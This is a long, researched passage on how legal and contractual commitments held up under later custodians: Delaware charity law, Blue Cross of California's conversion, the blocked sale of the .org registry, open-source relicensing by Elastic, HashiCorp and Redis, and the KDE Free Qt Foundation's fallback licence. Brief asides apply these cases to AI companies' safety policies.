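Many charities that operate in California are incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI's nonprofit is, and Delaware's courts start from corporate law instead of trust law. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963). After the founder of a charitable foundation died, its members split into two factions over grants. The directors settled the dispute by giving about 55% of the assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation that one faction would control. An adopted daughter of the founder sued, arguing that the directors were trustees and could not hand control of the money to someone else.

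The court disagreed. It held that no trust, in the technical sense, arises when a donor gives property to a charitable corporation without conditions. The directors must use the property for the corporation's purposes, but judges review their choices as they would a business decision. The foundation's charter allowed it to give away its capital as well as its income for the good of mankind, so the grant was lawful.

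Queen of Angels would not necessarily have won in Delaware, because even there a corporation must keep to the purposes in its charter, and running only clinics did not fit the hospital's. The states are more likely to differ if a board amends the purposes first. *Denckla* does not settle that question, because the new foundation had almost the same purposes as the old one. Courts also differ on how much a charity's fundraising binds it. The California judges counted the hospital's appeals to the public against it, whereas Brody (2004) points out that even a gift solicited for a specified purpose does not always count as restricted.

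Delaware's highest court was somewhat stricter in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). It repeated that judges cannot second-guess a charity's reasonable decisions, but held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that clearly threatens either is outside the corporation's powers.

The duty did little for the people who brought the case. Fred Kirby, the last surviving member of his family's foundation, had the power to choose new members, who elected the directors. He made his wife and children members, and together they replaced the board, which included his siblings. The court accepted that he had concealed this and had meant to strengthen his immediate family's control, but it let the change stand because his opponents had not shown that it harmed the foundation's beneficiaries. The special duty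 restricts what custodians may do with a charity's assets but does little to limit how they choose their successors.

Enforcement is also weak. In a dispute over control of Howard Hughes's medical research charity, the administrator of Hughes's estate sued alongside the attorney general. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), the courts removed the administrator from the case because only the attorney general could bring it. Yet the attorney general may not learn of a sale in time. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in DELAWARE* lists no defined requirement that a charity notify the attorney general before selling its assets.

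### Blue Cross of California

Queen of Angels planned to spend its rent on other charitable work. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer founded in 1937, moved nearly all its business into a company that could take outside investors. The company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* traces the plan to the late 1980s, when the insurer nearly became insolvent. By 1991 it was very profitable, but as a nonprofit it could not sell shares to raise capital. It could not simply become a for-profit company either, because the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association allowed only nonprofits to hold the main licence for the Blue Cross name.

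In August 1992 the insurer proposed a way around this to its regulator, the California Department of Corporations. It would stay a nonprofit but create a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sell part of it to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992) reported that WellPoint would take over nearly all of the insurer's operations. Blue Cross would keep about four-fifths of the shares, and each of its shares would have ten times the voting power of a public share, giving it about 98% of the votes. Its chairman, Leonard Schaeffer, would run both organizations.

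The department did consider whether managers would profit from the restructuring, and after discussions with it, Blue Cross dropped a plan to give them stock options. But when the department approved the restructuring in January 1993, it did not ask for any compensation for the public. California required a nonprofit that became a for-profit company to give the value of its assets to charity, but Blue Cross could point out that it had not converted, because only its subsidiary, WellPoint, was for-profit. WellPoint's stock sale that month raised $517 million.

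Consumer groups and the state's medical association called this a loophole, and legislators introduced a bill to charge Blue Cross retroactively. The bill died after Blue Cross agreed in August 1993 to give $100 million to charity over 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994). That was about $5 million a year, while WellPoint's market value was well over $2 billion.

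The same month, Gary Mendoza took over the Department of Corporations. He told Blue Cross in December that the agreement was inadequate, and the following April he asked for at least $100 million in 1994 alone, plus 40% of the insurer's WellPoint shares for a new foundation. Another insurer, Health Net, had endowed a foundation with $300 million and 80% of its stock when it converted in 1992, and Blue Cross was almost ten times larger. Blue Cross replied that no statute entitled the state to the shares. Mendoza threatened enforcement action, and the state argued that a tax-exempt organization owed the public the full value of its assets, including its whole stake in WellPoint.

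In May 1994 the national association removed the original obstacle by amending its bylaws to let for-profit companies hold the main Blue Cross licence. That September Blue Cross proposed to convert completely and give all its remaining assets to two new foundations.

The parties still had to agree on what the assets were worth and who would control the foundations. Mendoza insisted on testing the company's value by putting it up for sale, and a rival insurer, Blue Shield of California, offered up to $4.8 billion. WellPoint rejected the offer and arranged a merger with Health Net's parent company instead. Mendoza objected that the proposed foundations were too close to WellPoint, and a consumer group feared that they would become its lobbying arm. Mendoza approved the plan in September 1995, after requiring changes to the foundations' board and a ban on their political activity.

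The merger collapsed that December in a dispute between the two chief executives over who would run the new company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*, the approved plan would have given the foundations $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares. Mendoza announced that Blue Cross still owed the public the money.

Blue Cross completed its conversion in May 1996. It had distributed more than $3.2 billion in assets to the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). This was more than 30 times what the legislature had accepted in 1993.

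The law supported Mendoza, but Governing's *Stinging the Blues* attributes much of his success to the company's political mistakes. It had insulted a leading legislator and annoyed the governor by hesitating to join an insurance pool he was promoting. It also helped the state that Blue Cross had kept 80% of WellPoint, so most of the value still belonged to a nonprofit when the regulator changed its mind. If Blue Cross had sold all its shares in 1993 and spent the money, Mendoza would have had much less to recover.

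### Money in place of control

None of this money gave the public a say in how the insurer treated its customers. The foundations had to reduce their votes in WellPoint to less than 5% within five years. After Health Net's earlier conversion, its foundation became the largest shareholder in Health Net's parent company, but the foundation's shares carried no votes. When the merger with WellPoint failed, the foundation's lawyer could only complain that the public interest was the major loser.

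Within a few years, WellPoint's share price had tripled and it was the fourth-largest health insurer in the country. Consumer advocates attributed part of that growth to steep premium increases and reduced care, according to California Healthline's *Los Angeles Times Examines WellPoint's Six-Year Recovery, Expansion*. Under the old charter, critics could have argued that such practices betrayed the insurer's charitable purpose of providing affordable coverage, but it no longer had a charitable purpose after 1996.

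The exchange may still have been good for the public. Sylvia Law, a Columbia University professor who wrote a book on Blue Cross, told Governing that competition had long ago forced these insurers to behave like ordinary companies. If she is right, Californians gave up control that no one was using and received two independent foundations, which gave away more than $600 million in their first few years. But $3 billion is small relative to a state's health system, and the foundations' own chief executives called it barely a drop in the bucket, according to Sullivan in *Foundation*.

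Exchanging control for money would weaken a safety commitment more than a charitable insurer's mission. A foundation can replace some of the insurer's work by paying for treatment at somebody else's clinic. A foundation that has given up control of an AI developer can pay for safety research, but it cannot delay the release of a dangerous model. The same problem arose in OpenAI's recapitalization.

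Other states had similar disputes, with very different results. The figures below come from Governing and Community Catalyst.

| State | How officials handled the change | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri (St. Louis plan) | Regulators let about 80% of the business move into a for-profit subsidiary, then sought the assets and prevailed in court | A health foundation with stock later worth about $400 million |
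| Wisconsin | The governor and attorney general backed the insurer's own proposal | $250 million for two medical schools |
| Virginia | The attorney general negotiated a payment | $175 million, which the state used for debt relief |
| Georgia | The insurance commissioner approved the change, and nine consumer groups sued | A settlement worth an estimated $70 million |
| Nevada | Regulators did not value the insurer before a Colorado plan bought it | $1.5 million for a children's health foundation |
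| Maryland | The insurance commissioner refused the conversion in 2003 | No payment, but the insurer remained a nonprofit |

The amounts depended heavily on whether an official or a consumer group was willing to fight. Even a large payment did not guarantee that the money would serve the original purpose, as Virginia showed. Only Maryland kept the assets and the mission together. After the refusal, its legislature imposed a moratorium on conversions, which led the insurer's Delaware affiliate to renegotiate its position so that the new law would not cover it.

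### The attempted sale of .org

In 2019 another nonprofit, the Internet Society, tried to sell a valuable public asset, the .org registry, to investors. The registry is the central database that every .org web address depends on, and its operator charges a wholesale fee for each name. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, chooses registry operators. In 2002 it awarded .org to the Internet Society, which promised to run the registry for noncommercial users and created a separate nonprofit, Public Interest Registry, to do so.

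In November 2019 the registry announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate* (Murphy, 2020) put the price at $1.13 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt to help finance its own sale. The Internet Society would gain an endowment of about $1 billion. As the registry's only member, the Internet Society would normally have protected the registry's mission, but it also had the most to gain from the sale. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry, called the deal's secrecy "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).

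But the Internet Society could not complete the sale without ICANN's written approval. The registry's contract with ICANN required this approval for any change of control, although ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) record that ICANN asked the registry for more information three times and that the two sides agreed to extend the deadline five times.

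Ethos and the registry tried to win approval by offering several safeguards, which they proposed to write into the registry's contract with ICANN:

- They would limit price increases under a fixed formula until June 2027.
- A new Stewardship Council could veto changes to the registry's policies on free expression and on the use of customers' data.
- The registry would set up a fund for projects that benefited .org users, but they did not specify how much money it would contain.
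- The registry would publish an annual report on how well it was keeping these promises.

As California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra supervised ICANN because it was a charity registered in the state. His office sent ICANN a subpoena with 35 questions in January 2020, according to The NonProfit Times' *California AG Questioning The Sale of .ORG*. In a letter dated 15 April, he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" of the deal. He objected to the debt, to how little anyone knew about Ethos and its investors, and, in a passage Gizmodo quoted, to handing the registry to a firm that "exists to profit from millions of nonprofit and non-commercial organizations". He promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. ICANN's board, which had been about to decide, dropped the item from its agenda and agreed on one last extension,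 Domain Name Wire reported.

The board refused consent on 30 April. It objected that the loan would serve the seller and the investors, not the registry, which might be unable to repay or refinance it. Ethos had no experience running a registry and had not fully disclosed who its investors were. Ethos said it expected to keep the registry for ten years, but nothing bound it to do so. The board also saw no evidence that the registry had to become a for-profit company to pursue the improvements Ethos described. Finally, Pennsylvania, where the registry was incorporated, had not yet approved the conversion.

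The safeguards did not persuade the board either. The registry's own directors would have had to approve the members of the Stewardship Council, so the board thought the council could become "captured by or beholden to" the owners. ICANN would also have had to enforce the promises for years. As a nonprofit, the registry already had a mission and an advisory council, and the board saw no reason for ICANN to take over their work so that Ethos could have its preferred corporate structure.

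### Why the consent right worked, and who guards the guardian

ICANN had no share in the $1 billion, so it could consider the public's interest without giving up a windfall. The sale also needed ICANN's approval, so it could block the sale by refusing, without first proving its case to a judge. Anyone who thought the refusal unreasonable would have had to challenge it. An attorney general who discovers a completed sale is in a weaker position because he must persuade a court to undo it.

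Timing also mattered. ICANN's first deadline was 19 January 2020, four days before Becerra's subpoena arrived, so without extensions it would have decided before he asked any questions. The registry had to agree to those extensions, and a less patient seller might have refused. Anyone who drafts a consent right should therefore give the holder enough time to investigate, or at least provide that silence counts as a refusal.

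The outsider this device relies on can also be captured. ICANN gave critics reason to worry in 2019, when it removed the limit on .org prices a few months before the sale. Public comments had run 3,252 to 6 against the proposal, according to IP Twins' *ORG* (2020). Lifting the limit presumably made the registry more attractive to a buyer seeking a profit. No one can tell how ICANN would have voted without Becerra's letter. Its board said the letter was only one factor and did not require the outcome, but it also acknowledged his power to check whether ICANN was following its charter.

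The Blue Cross association shows how an outside guardian can abandon its own rule. Its licence rule kept Blue Cross of California a nonprofit in 1992, when the insurer otherwise had good reason to convert. But the association was made up of the insurers it was supposed to restrain, and by the end of 1992 insurers in Indiana and Wisconsin had also created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. In 1994 the association changed the rule, and conversions and sales to for-profit companies spread across the country. ICANN was more independent of the registry than the association was of its insurers, and a public official supervised it. But when ICANN's board refused the registry's request, it invited the registry to apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved the conversion, and a later board could decide differently.

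## Open-source licences changed by their owners: Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis

The Internet Society needed ICANN's approval to sell the .org registry, but a company that owns an open-source program can often change its licence without anyone's approval. The software companies Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all changed their licences between 2021 and 2024, and Redis did so after publicly promising that it never would.

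A program is open source if its licence lets anyone read, use, modify and share the code for any purpose, including competing with the company that wrote it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the usual definition and approves licences that meet it. Businesses build systems on open-source programs partly because they expect the freedom to use and modify the code to last.

### How an owner can change the terms

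The copyright in a piece of code belongs to whoever wrote it or to their employer, and anyone else needs permission to copy it. A licence gives that permission on certain conditions. *Permissive* licences, such as the BSD, MIT and Apache licences, require little more than keeping the copyright notices, so anyone may put the code into a closed commercial product. *Copyleft* licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the same licence. A cloud company can avoid that duty by running the program on its own servers, since its customers never receive a copy. The Affero version, the AGPL, closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users its source code.

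The conditions bind everyone except the owner, who needs no permission to use its own code. The owner can therefore publish version 7 under an open licence and version 8 under a restrictive one, a change called *relicensing*. It generally cannot take version 7 back from people who already have it. Redis (2024) confirmed that users could keep earlier releases under the old terms indefinitely. But software without security fixes soon becomes risky to run, and Redis promised critical patches for those releases only until version 9.0 came out.

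Outsiders write part of many open-source programs and own the copyright in what they write. Some companies therefore ask each contributor to sign a *contributor licence agreement* (CLA), which gives the company broad rights over the contribution. HashiCorp's CLA includes a permanent right to sublicense, which allows the company to set any terms it wants, as Edge (2023) explains in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*. The agreement's introduction used to state that its purpose was to "ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". HashiCorp later changed the ending to "source code-available licenses" and left the legal terms unchanged. The assurance had appeared only in the introduction, so contributors who relied on it probably never had a right to enforce it.

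Suppose a company publishes a program under the GPL, and 1,000 outsiders have each written part of it. If they have all signed a CLA like HashiCorp's, the company can change the licence of the next version without asking any of them.

If none of them has signed, the company holds their code only under the GPL, so it must distribute the combined program under the GPL too. To change the licence, it needs permission from all 1,000 people. Even if it has an independent 99% chance of getting each person's permission, its chance of getting all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten will refuse or never reply, and the company must remove or rewrite their code. It could probably do that for ten people, but if only 60% agreed, it would have to replace the work of 400.

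If a project has a permissive licence, the company can release new versions under stricter terms without the contributors' consent, even if they never signed a contributor licence agreement (CLA). The permissive licence already lets anyone do this with their code. The company only has to keep the contributors' copyright and licence notices.

| | No CLA | CLA with broad rights |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | The company can restrict new versions without asking (Redis) | The company can restrict new versions without asking |
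| Copyleft licence | The company needs every contributor's consent or must replace their code (the Linux kernel) | The company can restrict new versions without asking (Terraform) |

Redis belongs in the first cell. Commenters in the discussion *Redis is no longer free software* (2024) pointed out that its core program had no CLA before 2024, and Willison (2024) counted contributions from more than 700 people. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, wrote that he chose the BSD licence partly so that he could someday make a commercial version without collecting signatures.

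When a copyleft program has a CLA, anyone can exercise the rights in the GPL, but only the company can also sell the code under a closed licence. A speaker whose talk LWN reported called this "asymmetry".

### Three changes and three forks

MongoDB set the precedent in October 2018, a year after it went public, when it moved its database from the AGPL to a licence it had written, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Under the SSPL, a company that offers the program as a service must publish the source code of everything it uses to run that service, including its monitoring, backup and hosting software. The OSI has not approved the licence. According to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), software companies had moved about 18 projects from open-source licences to others by late 2024.

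Users who dislike a licence change can *fork* the program, which means copying the last open version and developing it independently. The changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis led to forks, but MongoDB's did not.

| Program | Old licence | New licence | Fork | Later open-source option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Apache | SSPL or Elastic License, February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | AGPL, announced August 2024 |
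| Terraform | Mozilla Public License, a mild copyleft licence | Business Source License, August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | None as of March 2026 |
| Redis | BSD | Redis Source Available License or SSPL, March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | AGPL, May 2025 |

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies install in their own systems. In Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II*, the company's founder complained that some cloud providers sold the program as a service without contributing anything back, and that others had misused Elastic's trademarks. The Open Source Initiative called Elastic's new licence terms "fauxpen", according to WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing*. Amazon, the main target, copied the last version released under the Apache licence and developed it as OpenSearch.

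Three years later Elastic added the AGPL as an option and argued that its plan had worked. It said it had known a fork would follow, and that Amazon was now fully invested in its own version under a different name. In September 2024 Amazon gave that fork, OpenSearch, to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects for many companies. OpenSearch was still active in August 2026, when Prakash interviewed a member of the project for *OpenSearch Is Done Being Called "the Elasticsearch Fork"* (2026).

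Terraform lets engineers describe servers and networks in text files and then builds them automatically. HashiCorp, its owner, announced that future versions would be free for almost any use except in products that competed with HashiCorp's. Each version reverts to the earlier Mozilla licence after four years. This happens without HashiCorp's cooperation, so it is a real fallback, but four-year-old software of this kind is a poor substitute for the current version.

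More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore the open licence and keep it forever. HashiCorp did not restore it, so the objectors started OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation. They could build only on code that HashiCorp had released under the old licence, and *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) mentions early claims of copyright infringement between the two projects. Edge doubted that even a sincere promise from HashiCorp to keep the licence open would have been reliable, since a new owner could drop it. IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp in 2024 and completed the purchase in February 2025.

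Redis, which stores data in memory so that programs can reach it quickly, is the clearest case of a later custodian dropping a promise. After the company restricted some add-on modules in August 2018, its co-founder Yiftach Shoolman tried to calm users with a blog post saying that the core program's licence "will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018). Sanfilippo stepped back from running the project in 2020 and, according to Socket, said he was leaving it with people who cared about "the legacy of the community spirit of Redis".

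The company changed the modules' licence again in November 2022 (Goodwin, 2024) and the core program's in March 2024. By then it had a new chief executive, Rowan Trollope, who recalls in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (2025) that the company spent a year evaluating alternatives first. Contributors had little they could enforce, because a blog post was not part of any agreement with them and the BSD licence allowed the change. The same announcement required future contributors to sign a CLA.

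Sanfilippo returned in November 2024, and the company added the AGPL in May 2025. He wrote, as antirez, that software developers had never accepted the SSPL as an open licence. Trollope said the 2024 change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but he admitted that it had damaged relations with the community.

Neither Elastic nor Redis restored its old permissive licence, which had let anyone build closed products from the code. The AGPL does not allow this. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, suggested that the AGPL might become the licence companies settle on, because it is open source but discourages large cloud providers. However, Redis had rejected the AGPL in 2018 because it did not stop those providers from selling the program as a service. Both companies also kept their restrictive licences alongside the AGPL, and an owner that has collected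 broad rights from contributors can still withdraw the AGPL from later versions.

### The companies' complaint about cloud providers

The companies had a real grievance. HashiCorp was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its open products, and a rival could sell them without bearing that cost. Redis complained that most commercial sales of its software went through the largest cloud providers. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete"*, a Redis representative said a large American company had used Redis for years before discovering it had been paying Google. If the company that writes most of a program cannot earn enough to keep its programmers, users may end up with a free program that nobody maintains.

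The new restrictions were also fairly narrow. Ordinary users could still read the code, change it and run it in their own businesses without paying. A custodian could honestly regard this as a justified revision that gave up one freedom to keep funding the software.

The new licences removed the right to compete with the owner, which protects everyone else from the owner's later decisions. Businesses using Terraform now had to guess what HashiCorp would count as competition, and HashiCorp could launch a new product that overlapped with theirs. Each owner also decided alone that the change was justified, though it stood to gain from the change. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026), a study of these same three cases, reports that accusations of freeriding became the justification for changing the rules unilaterally.

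Other projects with a similar complaint have chosen a stricter open-source licence. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers, moved from the MIT licence to the GPL. According to the Russian news report *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had copied unfinished code without credit, and some had used AI tools to rewrite it and hide the copying. Wine, which runs Windows software on other systems, made a similar move in 2002. Asahi and Redis could both change their terms because a permissive licence lets a project adopt stricter ones, whether open-source or not. A rule that had stopped Redis from changing its licence might also have stopped Asahi from adopting the GPL to protect its work.

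*Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) describes how companies can also restrict access without changing the licence. Perforce stopped developing and releasing Puppet, a tool for managing servers, in public. After buying VMware, Broadcom began charging for ready-to-run software packages from VMware's Bitnami business that had been free. The company behind Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs, also began charging for stable releases that had been free, even though Linkerd belongs to a foundation. The licences had never guaranteed the access that users lost.

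### What happened to contributors and revenue

Foster's 2024 study tested whether outside programmers left after these changes. She collected every *commit*, or recorded change to the code, from the main public repository of each program and each fork. She matched frequent contributors with their employers using profiles and email addresses, and searched by hand when those failed. She counted people as frequent contributors if they had made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five for one of the other projects.

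The makeup of Elasticsearch's and Terraform's contributors barely changed after the new licences, because few were outsiders to begin with. In the year before its licence change, Elasticsearch had 67 frequent contributors who worked for Elastic and three who did not. A year later, it had 65 and two. Terraform had two outsiders both before and after its change.

In the year before Redis changed its licence, twelve outsiders made 54% of all commits and six employees made 28%. Employees added 80% of the new lines of code, but a few very large changes inflated that figure. Redis's claim that others took without giving back was therefore weaker than Elastic's, at least in programming. In the six months after the change, no outsider made five or more commits. Amazon and other large companies employed some of the people who left.

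The forks attracted more varied contributors than the original programs:

- **Valkey** had 29 frequent contributors from ten companies in its first six months, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. After a year, according to Foster's 2026 update, it had 52 from 13 companies.
- **OpenTofu** had 31 from 11 organizations in its first year. None had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn its code from scratch. One company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines.
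- **OpenSearch** depended heavily on Amazon at first. Amazon's frequent contributors wrote 80% of the added lines in the first year and 63% in the last year before it joined the Linux Foundation.

Foster chose cases in which a fork survived, so her figures cannot show how often that happens. Commits also don't measure planning, user support and other work. In *Before and After the Switch*, Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026) compared contributors in the year before and the year after four licence changes, including MongoDB's and Terraform's. They found no mass exodus of the most active outsiders, and overall activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, but they concluded that relicensing may stall a community's growth. Together, the two studies suggest that the threat of losing contributors restrains a company that depends on them but has little effect on one that writes nearly all the code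 itself.

It is harder to tell whether the companies gained financially. RedMonk (2024) compared revenue, market value and profit before and after the changes at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. It also looked at Confluent, a data company that had changed its licence before it went public and so had no published figures from before the change. Revenue kept rising at all four, but no faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable when RedMonk wrote.

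This is weak evidence, because it covers only four companies and there is no way to know what would have happened if they had kept their old licences. Steady growth could mean that the new licences made no difference, or that they prevented a decline. RedMonk also disclosed that three of the four were its clients. Still, the companies had justified the change as financially necessary, and their published results do not clearly support that.

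Stannard, a software maintainer, argues in *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem* that relicensing a popular program now carries almost no risk for its owner, because enough users pay and the loudest critics were never going to become customers. Stannard sells support for his own open-source project, so he has an interest in persuading users to pay. But his advice would help users bind an owner. A business can offer to sponsor a program in return for a written agreement that the business's licence will not change while the sponsorship lasts. The contract gives that business an enforceable right and the owner some income to lose, but it does not help users who cannot afford to sponsor.

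### What has kept other licences open

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, combines a copyleft licence with scattered ownership. Contributors keep their copyright and sign no CLA. They only certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. Edge estimates that tens of thousands of people and companies own parts of the kernel, which makes changing its licence practically impossible. This protection does not depend on a board staying loyal, and a buyer cannot acquire the power to relicense Linux because no one holds that power.

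The drawback is that justified revision also becomes almost impossible. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has spent eight years moving to the Apache licence, although its old licence was also open source. *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026) reports that new contributions have carried the new licence since 2019, but that the project was still finishing relicensing its older code in November 2026. UTCLE, a legal education program, notes that such efforts can take years or fail. If the kernel's licence turned out to have a serious flaw, its contributors could do little to fix it.

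The Free Software Foundation, the charity behind the GPL, took nearly the opposite approach. For decades it asked contributors to many of its programs to assign it their copyright, which gave one organization the power to relicense. In return, the foundation promises in its standard assignment contract that it and its successors will distribute the work only on terms that let everyone share it. HashiCorp had put a similar assurance in the introduction to its CLA, whereas the foundation's promise is a term of its contract with each contributor. Edge adds that the foundation's charitable purpose would probably prevent it from adopting a closed licence even without that promise. Contributors could therefore sue over the contract, and an attorney general could enforce the charitable purpose.

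Neutral foundations such as the Linux Foundation protect a program mainly by removing it from a single company's control. They can also hold its trademark, since an open-source licence usually gives no right to the program's name. When Redis changed its terms, it also banned other companies from using "Redis" in their product names, so the people who wanted to keep the old licence had to find a new name and persuade users to adopt it. If a neutral foundation had owned the name, the company would have had to rename its restricted version instead. Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, adds that a fork may also lose the web domain and the channel for updates.

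How much a foundation protects depends on its rules and its members. The Linux Foundation is a trade association rather than a charity, and Kubernetes, one of its most important projects, uses CLAs. Edge thought a future licence change there was unlikely but conceivable if control of the foundation changed or the industry's interests shifted. The Blue Cross association made a similar change in 1994 when it dropped its nonprofit rule. Some foundations have less power over their projects. Stannard calls the .NET Foundation, which supports software for Microsoft's .NET platform, powerless to stop its projects from leaving and relicensing.

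### When a fork protects the purpose

A fork requires a legal right to copy the code, people who can maintain it and somebody to pay them. Two days after Redis changed its licence, a small group announced Redict, a fork under a copyleft licence with no contributor licence agreement. Redict (2024) called this "an irrevocable promise" and contrasted it with Redis's 2018 pledge. It was a firmer legal commitment than Valkey's, which uses the same permissive licence that had allowed Redis to change its terms. But Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, and it had more than 700 contributors by May 2025, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. Redict shut down in November 2026 without building a lasting community, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026).

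The successful forks all had backers with a business reason to keep the code open. Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a service, and the companies that did most of the work on OpenTofu sold products built around Terraform. Their interests happened to match those of ordinary users, but a purpose that no wealthy company shares is much less likely to survive this way.

Forks can also rescue a program that its owner no longer wants. In October 2026 the people behind Rocky Linux took over OpenRadioss, engineering software that Siemens had dropped. According to Hall's *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster*, contributors had to restore missing components before they could rely on the software.

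When a fork succeeds, it restores nearly everything users lost, because a copy of a program can do the same work as the original. A company that has switched to OpenTofu has little reason to care what IBM does with Terraform.

An AI company's safety policy is different, because its purpose is to restrain the company that wrote it. If a developer drops its promise to delay dangerous models, a competitor can adopt the old policy, but the first developer can still release its next model without delay. Employees who object can leave and start their own company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The new company may be more careful, but the old one keeps its models and its power to change its policy, and it loses some of the people most likely to argue with it.

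The threat of departure can still influence a company that depends heavily on the people who might leave, as Redis did on its outside contributors. But all twelve of those contributors stopped contributing, and Redis took more than a year to offer an open licence again. A similar delay in correcting a broken safety promise may make the correction useless.

The Linux kernel's contributors have more power to block a licence change, because each owns code that Linux needs and can refuse new terms before anyone adopts them. An AI company normally writes its safety policy alone, so no outsider owns a part of the policy that the company would have to replace. To give outsiders similar power, the company would have to depend on something they control, such as a licence to essential technology that ends if the company drops the policy. It could also agree to a fallback clause, like the one that covers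 the programming toolkit Qt, before it has a reason to break its promise.

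## The Qt agreement: a software promise that passed through several owners

Qt is a toolkit that supplies ready-made code for windows, menus, text and networking, so that a programmer can write an application once and run it on Linux, Windows, a Mac or a phone. Trolltech, a Norwegian company, released version 1.0 in 1996. That year a group of volunteers started KDE, a free desktop for Linux, and built it on Qt. They chose Qt because they thought it was the best framework available, according to a KDE statement reprinted in *Qt and the Future of KDE* (Webster, 2011).

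The choice left KDE dependent on Trolltech, because its programs used Qt throughout and switching toolkits would have meant rewriting most of them. KDE could not release its own fork either, because Qt's first licence forbade anyone to redistribute a modified version (Astals Cid, 2021, *The KDE Qt 5.15 patch collection*). If Trolltech had closed, KDE could have kept its old copies of Qt, but nobody could have lawfully distributed a repaired one. According to The Qt Company, which owns the toolkit today, KDE wanted Qt to stay available even if Trolltech went bankrupt or another company bought it. In June 1998 Trolltech and KDE e.V., the nonprofit that represents the project, set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation to guarantee this.

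### A licence granted in advance

The current agreement between the foundation and the company is the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement*, which dates from December 2015.

1. The company gives the foundation a permanent, irrevocable licence to publish Qt under the permissive BSD licence. This covers every free edition, past and future, and extends to each new one automatically.
2. The foundation promises not to use that licence as long as the company keeps publishing a free edition with everything the paid edition contains. The core libraries must be available under the GPL and under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library on certain conditions. New add-ons need only the GPL.
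3. The foundation may act if 12 months pass without a significant free release, or if the company releases a paid version and no matching free version follows within 12 months. The same limit applies to code that the company publishes before its official release. The board can also decide unanimously to act at any time.
4. The foundation must then give at least three months' notice. If the company fixes the problem in that time, the foundation cannot go ahead.
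5. If the problem continues, the foundation may publish Qt under the BSD licence and, if it wishes, under other open-source licences too.

The company has already granted the licence, so the foundation doesn't need the cooperation of an owner that has just broken the agreement. Nor does it need the owner to supply the code, because anyone can download the free editions.

The foundation's board has four members, two appointed by KDE and two by the company. Under the foundation's statutes (KDE Free Qt Foundation, 2013), KDE's members win a tied vote, so they can send the notice over the company's objection. A meeting normally needs three members, so the company's two could block one by staying away. But the members who attend can then call a second meeting on four weeks' notice, and that meeting needs no minimum attendance unless it is to change the statutes. Changing the required licences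 takes three of the four members, so each side needs at least one vote from the other. KDE's own board chooses its two representatives and can replace them.

The drafters also closed several loopholes. If the company moves a feature from Qt into another software package, that package becomes part of Qt under the agreement. The company can stop supporting Windows or Apple's systems only if it stops for paying customers too and publishes the code specific to that system under the BSD licence. Outside programmers sign a contributor licence agreement, as they did at HashiCorp, but Qt's must always give the company enough rights to honour the fallback. The company cannot introduce a new version of that contributor agreement without the foundation's approval.

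The company can end the agreement after three months' notice if KDE stops using Qt, disappears, or goes 24 months without an open-source release of its main software.

### What the company would lose

The company offers the same code under two licences. Anyone can use the free edition under copyleft, and businesses that dislike copyleft's conditions can buy a commercial licence. A carmaker that builds a closed dashboard system, for example, might buy one so that it doesn't have to let car owners replace the Qt code inside. Sales of commercial licences pay for most of Qt's development, according to *New agreement with the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (Knoll, 2016).

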